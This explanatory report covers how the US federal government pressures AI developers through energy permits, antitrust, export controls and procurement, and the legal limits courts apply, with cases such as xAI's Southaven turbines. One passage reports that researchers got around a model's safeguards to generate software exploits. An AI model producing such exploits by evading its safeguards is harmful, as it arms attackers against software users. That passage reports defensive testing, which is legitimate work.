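# Government leverage over AI companies through permits, antitrust and contracts, and its legal limits

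## What powers give the federal government a hold over AI companies?

The US federal government can change what an AI company does through regulation or leverage. Regulation binds every company within the scope of a statute, or of a rule an agency makes under one. For example, a regulator might order every developer to test its models before release. Leverage is the ability to get a company to do something no law requires by controlling something else it needs. An official might tell a single developer that its permit will arrive sooner if it runs those tests. States and foreign governments also have leverage, but the subject here is federal leverage.

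Most of the pressure falls on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency may set a condition, which is something it asks for in return for a permit, a contract, a settlement or a decision to hold off. The government may also apply informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning, through a request, warning or hint with no binding order behind it. In mid-2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

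The government can also use its buying power to turn a voluntary scheme into something close to a rule. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises a licensing requirement. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that this disclaimer can make little difference even if it is sincere. Agencies that buy AI can give a better score to bidders who take part, and later make taking part a minimum requirement. It would then be mandatory, but only for developers that want the government's business.

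### Permits, antitrust and contracts

Frontier models run in data centres. US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption, and are projected to use 325 to 580 by 2028, according to Department of Energy figures quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Some builders can get on-site generation, often gas turbines, sooner than utility power. Both require permits, and an agency that can grant or delay a permit has leverage over the AI developer waiting for it, or over the cloud provider that rents the developer computing power. Chip makers have an indirect stake because their customers can't use the chips without electricity. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a thought experiment in which officials press permitting bodies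 to move more compliant companies up the queue. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that siting is mostly a state and local matter and that no single federal permit applies to every project.

Antitrust law forbids agreements and mergers that harm competition, and the abuse of monopoly power. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it, and they can investigate a company, sue it, settle with it or leave it alone. They have many reasons to examine frontier developers, which depend on much larger companies that are also their rivals. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The three cloud providers, which also make AI models, got equity, some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and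 promises from the developers to spend billions on their services. The FTC can demand non-public information for a study, so it obtained the terms without having to accuse any company of wrongdoing. Chip makers and defence contractors are also subject to antitrust enforcement, especially when they want to make a large acquisition, which they must report to the agencies beforehand.

Companies sometimes want these agencies to grant them something, as well as to leave them alone. Several asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow AI development together, a request covered in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC also has a separate power to protect consumers. By the end of September 2026, it was using that power, rather than its antitrust power, to investigate Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to CBS News' *FTC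 investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

Contracts were the instrument the administration was using in the spring of 2026, Whitford (2026) reported in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys more technology than any other federal body, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes how its requirements can spread well beyond military systems. They spread through the supply chain because a contractor that builds a developer's model into its own product has to certify that the product meets the government's terms, so it writes those terms into its agreement with the developer. Tillipman notes that one Energy Department clause on AI applies to subcontractors at every tier. A developer may therefore face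 federal terms without having signed a federal contract.

A federal ban on an AI company could also hurt its customers and suppliers. Figma, a design software company, uses Anthropic's model Claude for AI features in products it sells to agencies. In May 2026 it warned investors that a federal ban on Anthropic could hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and also does business with the military, so an order to choose between them would leave it much worse off than Figma. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) calls those chips vital to Anthropic's survival.

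Export control law also gives the government leverage. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used it to require Anthropic to get a licence before sharing two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including its own employees. According to Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everybody. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and produced code that exploited software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

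According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal basis for the controls included a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, addressing the concern that had led to the controls. It had also promised the government early access to future models and computing power for joint research, and Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Commerce had used its legal authority to require a licence, and its leverage shows in the promises of early access and computing power.

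Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic's share prospectus listed the risk of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. Prospectuses list nearly everything that could go wrong, so this is poor evidence of how likely such action is, but it does mean that the company thought the risk real enough to tell investors about.

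### Who acts

All of these powers come from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. Congress can also set purchasing requirements itself. It once required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors built accessibility into their ordinary commercial products because, according to Tillipman, that cost less than maintaining two versions.

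The President directs the agencies through executive orders and memoranda, and through the power to dismiss their heads. The dismissal power grew on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Until then, the law allowed a President to remove an FTC commissioner only for cause. The Court held that limit unconstitutional, so a commissioner who resists a White House request on antitrust enforcement now risks dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling also overturned the 1935 precedent that courts had relied on to protect members of other commissions.

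Federal agencies exercise these powers day to day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Army Corps of Engineers each handle some energy permits. The FTC and the Justice Department handle antitrust, and the Pentagon and the General Services Administration are central to the government's purchases of AI. States matter mainly because they hold powers that the federal government would need. Texas regulators approve the gas turbines that AI companies install there, and they have let data centres start up thousands of pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. OpenAI's flagship data centre, in Abilene, uses such turbines. Courts act only after somebody sues.

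### Discretion, and the government as buyer

How much an official can ask for depends on agency discretion, the room a statute leaves for the agency to choose. Some statutes leave little, requiring the agency to issue a permit to any applicant who meets the listed standards. Others are so open that a judge has "no law to apply", and courts will not review the agency's choice. The Congressional Research Service gives the decision not to bring an enforcement case as the standard example. The Supreme Court presumes that courts cannot second-guess that decision, though a statute with clear guidelines can overcome the presumption. This matters for leverage because an official who denies a permit has to give reasons that a judge may read, while one who quietly drops an investigation after the company makes a concession usually does not.

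Agencies have less freedom to act when they rely on a stretched reading of an old statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation. They also want clear authorisation from Congress on questions of great economic and political significance.

The levers also differ in the kind of power the government uses. When it grants a permit or sues to stop a merger, it uses sovereign power, as lawmaker and enforcer. The company cannot go to a competing government, and the agency needs authority from a statute. When the government buys software, it uses contracting power, and like any customer it can choose its supplier and negotiate terms. Procurement means both this buying and the rules that govern it.

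The government has powers over its suppliers that most customers lack. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that it can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier who objects generally has to keep performing and claim money later. Many military AI deals seem to use a looser form, the "other transaction" agreement, in which the supplier has only the protections it negotiated. In the market as a whole, the government is also "the largest buyer, the rule writer, and the gatekeeper", in Tillipman's words. The hardest disputes begin when officials use their power as regulators to win an argument over a contract, or their power as buyers to win one over regulation. Anthropic says the Pentagon did the first of these in February 2026, when the company refused its contract terms and the Pentagon declared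 it a security risk.

### What a court can do

A company that wants to challenge an agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It can argue that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure or made an "arbitrary and capricious" decision, which roughly means one without adequate reasons. An agency acts arbitrarily, for example, if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

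If the company wins, the court can set the action aside, which cancels it, issue an injunction ordering officials to do something or to stop, or send the decision back for a better explanation. If the court sends it back, the agency may reach the same result with sounder reasons. Lawyers disagree about how far a cancellation extends. In 2022 the government's chief Supreme Court advocate argued that a court may set an action aside only for the parties in the case, a position Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical", according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). A developer that sues over pressure on itself would get relief under either view, but its customers and cloud partners might not.

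The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages, but a supplier can seek them for breach of contract under the Tucker Act.

Courts never review much of what officials do with leverage. The APA covers only final agency action, meaning a finished decision with legal consequences, and some courts have refused to review negotiating positions and press releases. A hint over the telephone is even harder to challenge. The President is not an "agency" under the Act, so a company normally has to sue the officials who carry out a presidential order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some appeals courts more readily dismiss a case as moot when a government body, rather than a private party, has abandoned the disputed conduct. If an agency imposes a restriction, obtains promises from the company and lifts the restriction within three weeks, a court may have little left to decide.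 Companies can also bring constitutional claims, for which courts have separate tests of when pressure becomes coercion.

### Four questions to ask

Any act of leverage, whichever agency is behind it, invites the same four questions.

1. What does the company need? A permit that holds up a finished data centre gives an official far more to bargain with than a small contract the company could live without.
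2. Does the agency have legal discretion over it? If the law obliges the agency to say yes, the threat to say no is weak, though delay may still hurt.
3. Is the demand related to the purpose of the power? Congress grants each power for a reason, and a demand that has nothing to do with that reason is easier to attack.
4. What happens to a company that refuses? It may only miss out on a benefit. Coercion, in the everyday sense, leaves it no acceptable choice, by threatening to make it worse off than the law entitles it to be.

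Suppose a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to run a gas pipeline through a wetland to its new data centre, whose turbines cannot run without the gas. A Corps official offers to sign this month if the company lets the military use its next model without restrictions. The Corps has some discretion over timing and terms, but Congress gave it that discretion to protect waters, and the uses of an AI model have no bearing on a marsh. If the company refuses and its application waits its ordinary turn, it has lost only a favour, but if the application never moves again, the company has been denied the fair decision that the law owes it. The official would have had the same power, and the company the same wait, if the request had been for a narrower trench or the restoration of a marsh somewhere else, but most people would call that ordinary bargaining.

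## Which permits does a data centre's power supply need, and who controls them?

The wetlands permit in that example is one of the few approvals for a data centre's power supply that a federal official signs. The Federal Power Act leaves the siting of most power plants to the states. A company can buy electricity from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers through the utility, or build on-site generation. Each choice involves different officials, so the federal government may have strong leverage over one project and almost none over another of the same size.

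A data centre usually takes less time to build than a new power plant, so the company may have paid for the building and its chips before the electricity arrives. An official can therefore hurt the company without refusing a permit, by taking six extra months to decide. Most of the approvals in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's survey of federal permits.

| Approval | Who decides | Discretion | Effect of delay |
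|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit for turbines or backup generators | Usually a state or local agency, under a plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves | Moderate, mainly over pollution controls | The company cannot lawfully start building the plant |
| Grid connection for the data centre | The local utility or the transmission provider | Narrow for any one customer | The data centre waits, or builds its own plant |
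| Grid connection for a new power plant | The grid operator, under federal rules; the local utility if the plant is on-site | Narrow | Construction usually has to wait for the study |
| Transmission line | Mostly states | Broad | Can hold up supply to a whole area |
| Nuclear licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Broad on safety questions | A new or restarted reactor cannot run |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Broad | The turbines have no fuel |
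| Gas pipeline within one state | The state | Varies by state | The turbines have no fuel |
| Filling wetlands or crossing waters | Army Corps of Engineers; Michigan and New Jersey for some of their own waters | Narrow under general permits, broader for individual ones | Stops work at the site or the crossing |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Very broad | The company can look for private land |
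| Environmental review | The federal agency that grants the permit, land or money | Broad over scope and detail | Holds up the decision that depends on it |

### Air permits

On-site gas turbines usually fall under the Clean Air Act. Its New Source Review programme requires a company to get a permit before building a new source of pollution. A large plant in an area with clean air needs a "Prevention of Significant Deterioration" permit, which requires it to install the best available pollution controls. The rules are stricter where the air fails national standards, and lighter for small sources. Large sources also need a Title V operating permit, which lists their obligations in one enforceable document and lasts up to five years.

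The EPA writes the rules, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits. The EPA can object to a Title V permit or enforce the Clean Air Act itself, so it could act against a company that a state has approved. It can do much less to speed up a state's decision on an application. The Act gives the permitting agency a year to decide on a complete application for a large plant in a clean-air area, so a slow official could delay a company for most of a year without breaking any rule.

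Until recently these permits mattered little to most data centres. In November 2025 Virginia had more than 660 data centres but listed only 184 construction permits for them, nearly all covering diesel backup generators. These generators count as minor sources because they run only when the grid fails. Turbines that power a data centre around the clock are much more likely to need the demanding permits.

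### The grid

FERC regulates the transmission system, the high-voltage part of the grid. It requires a study before any new power plant connects, but it has had no standard process for large customers such as data centres, whose connections the local utility often studies instead. FERC can also approve some interstate lines when a state does not, but only in areas that the Energy Department has designated. By December 2025 the department had finalised no designations.

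In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting customers of more than 20 megawatts to the transmission system, which states and utilities had mostly handled. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the major grid operators, which run the transmission system across whole regions, to deal with rules that appeared inadequate for data centres. The orders stopped short of what the administration had asked for, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) described them as putting the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this a statement of duty rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

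In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia. PJM had proposed to sometimes reduce supply to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). In November PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes other operators' proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers that bring their own capacity.

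FERC is poorly suited to pressuring a single AI company, because it mostly acts through rules that cover every customer of a given kind, and the law forbids undue discrimination among them. FERC could defend a faster grid-connection study for a data centre that agrees to use less power during shortages, since that helps the grid, but it would struggle to justify the same treatment because a data centre's tenant agreed to have its models tested.

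Federal officials have an unusually direct say over whether a data centre in Memphis gets grid power. The city's power comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. The President appoints the Authority's board, which has to approve very large new customers.

### Approvals that federal agencies control

The federal government controls nuclear power more firmly than any other kind of generation. Any new plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and so does the restart of a closed one, such as the Three Mile Island unit that is to supply Microsoft. A company that buys power from an operating reactor may need no new approval, unless its contract outlasts the plant's licence. An initial licence lasts up to 40 years, and the Commission can renew it for 20 more. The Commission has wide discretion over technical questions of safety, but a company that finds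 the process too slow can burn gas instead.

FERC licenses private hydropower dams. Google has a 20-year agreement to buy power from two dams in Pennsylvania whose licences expire in 2030, so the deal depends on FERC renewing them. The state also has some control, because FERC cannot issue a licence until the state certifies that the dam meets water quality standards.

FERC also approves interstate gas pipelines, under a broad test of "public convenience and necessity". The 4.5-gigawatt gas plant planned at Homer City, Pennsylvania, needs FERC's approval for its connecting pipeline. A pipeline that stays within one state generally needs only that state's approval, as with the line that will feed Amazon's fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio. A company that wants to avoid FERC therefore has a reason to build near gas that is already in the state.

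Pipelines and power lines often cross wetlands, and the Army Corps of Engineers then has to authorise the work. It usually does so under a nationwide permit, a standing approval for a class of projects with small effects, which leaves officials little to bargain with. The Corps has more leverage when a project's effects are large enough to need an individual permit, and the state may again have to certify water quality.

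The government has the most discretion on federal land, where it is the landlord and can choose the tenant and negotiate the lease, within the statutes that govern the land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants. But the government's leverage as landlord depends on how much a company wants the site, and most data centres stand on private land.

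The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before they decide. The Act does not apply to a wholly private project that needs no federal permit, land or money. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Agencies can exempt classes of action with small effects, so an official's choice between an exemption and a full study may matter more to a company than the permit conditions do.

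### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that is now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to start up its Memphis data centres without waiting for enough grid power. The local health department permitted 15 turbines for the first data centre, Colossus 1, in July 2025, after the company had already run turbines there without a permit. For the second, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

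Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that those turbines would need no permit. It called them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. A subsidiary of xAI brought in 18 the next month. According to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, there were 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July, and the company added them without telling the state in advance. The regulator said the company did not have to give notice.

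The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce the law. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines, which could generate at least 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile away.

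Most of the legal argument has been over whether a turbine on a trailer is "stationary" and so needs an air permit. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers. In January 2026 the EPA wrote, in the preamble to a new rule on turbine emissions, that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. About two weeks later, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, thermal images showed xAI running 15 turbines without permits at Southaven. Neither the EPA nor the state required xAI to get a permit for them.

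The federal government then took xAI's side. On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its motion included a statement from a Pentagon official, who said that xAI's model Grok was of "paramount national security" importance and that the military had used it in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, later backed the motion.

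The government argued that the Constitution leaves the enforcement of federal law to the executive branch, which had considered and rejected the NAACP's theory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out a weakness in this argument. Enforcement discretion normally means choosing whether to pursue a rule-breaker, whereas here the regulators had never told xAI that the rule applied. xAI argued that it had relied on what the state regulator told it. It also warned the court in August that without the Southaven turbines Grok "would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga (2026).

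Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to let it end the suit. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that she accepted that the state had told the company it was exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source. She has yet to decide what penalties, if any, xAI owes.

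Mississippi regulates both the temporary turbines and the permanent ones replacing them. In a July order that xAI agreed to, the state set deadlines for retiring all 69 temporary turbines, the last by July 2027. It let 13 run past the original 12-month limit because of supply problems with the permanent plant. The company had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). The state's permit board had approved 41 permanent turbines in March. The NAACP and two other groups appealed, but the board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

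The company may have judged that speed justified the legal risk. The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, a small fraction of the $20 billion that SuperTalk Mississippi reports as the price of the planned Southaven data centre, although the court could find many violations. An order to switch off the turbines would have harmed the company far more.

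The case also shows a limit on what federal officials can offer. They were willing to protect a military supplier from an environmental lawsuit, which is a valuable favour whether or not anyone asks for something in return. So far they have failed, because Congress gave private citizens a right to sue and the judge would not let the Justice Department take it away. The state of Mississippi issued the permit that xAI needs for the long term.

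### Two executive orders on AI data centres

Presidents Biden and Trump both offered AI companies federal land and faster permits, but they asked for very different things in return. Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites where private companies could lease land for frontier AI data centres. The goal was to have the data centres operating by the end of 2027.

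Companies that won a lease would have had to meet several conditions.

- **Clean power:** They had to secure enough new clean generation to match the data centre's electricity needs.
- **Cost:** They had to pay for building and running the site and its power supply, so that other customers' bills would not rise.
- **Security:** They had to follow standards for protecting the buildings, the computer systems, the supply chain and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
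- **Model evaluation:** They had to assess what the models developed on the site meant for national security.

The order also set labour standards and called for companies to buy some of their chips from American factories. The condition on model evaluation comes closest to using a power over land to shape AI itself. No statute required developers to evaluate their models this way, but a company that wanted the land would have agreed to do it. The government could defend the link because it has a reason to care what tenants build on its military bases and at its nuclear laboratories. The order offered companies an inducement without taking anything from them, since those that disliked the terms could have built on private land.

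Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which the White House published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and equipment that serve them. A project qualifies for the order's benefits in any of four ways:

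1. its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
2. it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
3. it protects national security;
4. the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Under the order, qualifying projects may get loans, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy what they produce. The order also directs agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review, consider a new nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waters, and offer suitable federal land. It favours power sources available at any hour, such as gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, and drops the previous order's requirements for clean power and model evaluation.

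A large project can qualify on size or spending alone, which gives officials little leverage over it. They have more discretion in deciding which projects "protect national security", which smaller projects to designate, and who gets money or a lease. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that was turned down would need to sue under some other law. Trump removed the instruction to ask for model evaluations, but the agencies still lease land and could make evaluations a term of a future lease.

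### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In 2026 the administration asked companies for commitments on electricity bills in return for its support. Under a draft compact from early in the year, AI companies would have promised that their data centres would not raise household bills, strain water supplies or make the grid less reliable. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a version called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

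The pledge's signatories promised to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centres need, and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve those centres. They also said they would negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, under which they would pay for the capacity built for them whether or not they used it. In July the White House added about 200 signatories to the pledge.

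The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. The federal government would have trouble enforcing the pledge's central promise, because states regulate what utilities charge their customers. Even a company that means to pay its share has to agree terms with a utility and a state commission. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that in November, officials at the utility Entergy backed away from promises that its customers would not pay for the power infrastructure of a huge data centre project in Louisiana. Entergy's promises covered the same costs that the pledge is supposed to keep off household bills.

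Congress could turn the promises into law. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reported that Congress began to move on bills to do so in the same week as the July expansion. States can act without Congress. A 2025 Texas law requires data centres to take part in schemes that reduce demand and to agree to be disconnected first in a shortage.

The signatories had their own reasons to cooperate. Public anger about electricity bills threatens their projects, and a pledge restricts them less than a ban would. They also need permits, land and contracts from the administration that asked them to sign, so the request may have been hard to refuse even though it had no legal force. The request was at least closely related to their needs, since the new plants and power lines exist largely to serve them.

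## What stops an agency from tying a permit to an unrelated demand?

If a federal agency held up a data centre's permit until the company changed how customers may use its AI models, the company's strongest argument would come from the statute that governs the permit. Claims against the delay itself would be weaker because they take so long to resolve, and the constitutional cases that seem most relevant may not apply to a demand about a product.

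### The factors Congress chose

Courts enforce the rule against relying on factors that Congress did not intend an agency to consider, even when the agency's reason is important. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because doing so might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries. The Supreme Court rejected that reason because the Clean Air Act required the agency to judge whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, and diplomacy had no bearing on that judgment.

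Even a broadly worded statute limits what officials can demand. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups argued that FERC's predecessor could forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated because it had a duty to serve the "public interest". The Supreme Court held that those words take their meaning from the purpose of the energy statutes, which is to secure plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as the companies' costs. FERC would struggle to argue that its power over a gas pipeline extends to the usage policy of an AI model running in a data center that the pipeline supplies.

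The Army Corps of Engineers' own regulations set a similar limit. Before granting an individual permit, the Corps weighs a long list of public interests that ends with "the needs and welfare of the people", but any condition it adds must be directly related to the project's effects. Under that rule, the Corps official in the earlier marsh example could not ask for unrestricted military use of a model.

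Pressure from outside the agency can also undo a decision. In *D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe* (1971), a congressman had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless a disputed bridge went ahead. The Transportation Secretary approved the bridge, and a federal appeals court sent the decision back to be reconsidered on the merits. A White House aide who pressured a permitting agency could create the same problem.

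The company's main difficulty is proving the agency's motive. An official who wants a concession is unlikely to mention it in the decision, and courts normally look only at the file the agency compiled. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason seemed "contrived". But the Court also said that judges may not reject a decision simply because the agency had unstated reasons as well. If the Army Corps of Engineers has a real concern about a marsh and also wants something else from the applicant, a court may uphold its decision because of the marsh without examining the other motive.

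The Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies, so a company that objects to a condition in a state or local air permit would usually have to sue under state law.

### Delay

If an agency never decides, a court has no decision to set aside. The APA therefore requires agencies to finish their work "within a reasonable time" and lets courts order action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But a court can usually only order the agency to make a decision, which may still be to refuse the permit.

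Many courts judge delay by factors that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). The factors include the length of the delay, any timetable in the statute and the effect on the agency's other work. Judges tolerate delay more readily when it costs money than when it endangers health, so a company that is losing money on idle chips has a weaker case.

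Even when an agency misses a statutory deadline, a court might still decline to order it to act. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the same court found that the Food and Drug Administration had broken a 180-day limit on reviewing generic drugs. It still refused to order faster review, because that would have moved Barr's applications ahead of other companies'. The court added that an agency would find its priorities harder to defend if it had singled somebody out for bad treatment. A developer whose application stalled the week after the developer refused an official's request would therefore have a better case than one in a slow queue, if it could prove that the refusal caused the delay.

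Some statutes give companies more protection against delay. Since 2023, a company has been able to sue when an agency misses a deadline for environmental review, and the judge must normally set a new deadline no more than 90 days after the ruling. A state that takes more than a year to certify a project's water quality loses its right to object. This remedy is stronger because the company does not have to win a court order first.

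Many companies will not sue. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* points out that developers often have several projects before the government and may not want to expose the others to retaliation. A frontier AI developer may also have federal contracts and investigations to worry about.

### Permits and property rights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has used that rule to limit what officials can demand from landowners who need a permit.

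In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission worried that the house would block the public's view of the sea from the road, and it would approve the plan only if the couple let people walk across their beach. The Court held that a condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit, and it called a condition without one "an out-and-out plan of extortion". The commission's condition failed this test because letting people walk across the beach did nothing for the view from the road.

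*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much officials can demand. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved car park, and the city demanded land for a greenway along a creek and for a cycle path. The Court found a nexus between these demands and the flooding and traffic the project could cause, but it also required "rough proportionality". The city had to show that its demands roughly matched the harm from that particular project in kind and amount.

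Two later cases widened the rule. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency refused a permit to a landowner who would not pay for work on public wetlands miles away. The Court held that both tests cover demands for money, and that they apply even when the agency denies the permit because the owner refuses the demand. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county required a $23,420 traffic fee, set by its fee schedule, for putting a manufactured home on a plot. The Court held that conditions imposed by legislation are not exempt from the tests.

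Suppose an agency offers a developer an air permit for its gas turbines if the developer drops a ban on weapons design from its model's usage policy. Changing the usage policy would not reduce the turbines' air pollution, so the demand has no essential nexus with the permit. It also fails the rough proportionality test because nobody can measure a policy change against tons of nitrogen oxides. A demand for cleaner turbines would meet the nexus test, but the agency would still have to show that the demand's burden on the developer is roughly proportional to the pollution.

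The developer may not be able to use these tests, though. They apply when the government demands something it would have to pay for if it took it outright. The tests cover land and, since *Koontz*, money demanded from the owner of a particular plot. A usage policy sets the terms on which a company sells a service, and a law that changed those terms would ordinarily be regulation, for which the government owes no compensation.

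The company would have a better claim if the agency asked for free computing power or a copy of the model's weights, because the Court has treated personal property and trade secrets as property too. That claim is still uncertain, because in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court let the EPA use and disclose a pesticide maker's data as a condition of approving its products, as long as the company knew the terms when it applied. A demand about how people may use a model could also raise a free-speech claim, which courts would judge under different tests.

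### The offshore wind cases

The closest real dispute is over offshore wind. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop approving wind projects while they carried out a review. The Interior Department then acted against projects that already had permits.

On 16 April 2025 the Interior Department halted Empire Wind, which the Norwegian company Equinor was building off New York. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the Biden administration had rushed the approval. Equinor put the cost of the delay at about $50 million a week, but it negotiated rather than sued. A month later the department lifted the order, after talks between Trump and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Burgum welcomed what he called Hochul's willingness to move forward on gas pipeline capacity. Hochul denied making a deal, but in November New York approved a gas pipeline that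 it had previously refused. If there was a bargain, the government used one company's wind farm to get a state's concession on another company's pipeline, and no court ruled on whether it could legally do so.

In August the department stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. It cited national security and interference with other uses of the sea, but set out no findings. The project's owners sued, and on 22 September, after a month's stoppage, Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume. He found that the owners were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm if they had to wait.

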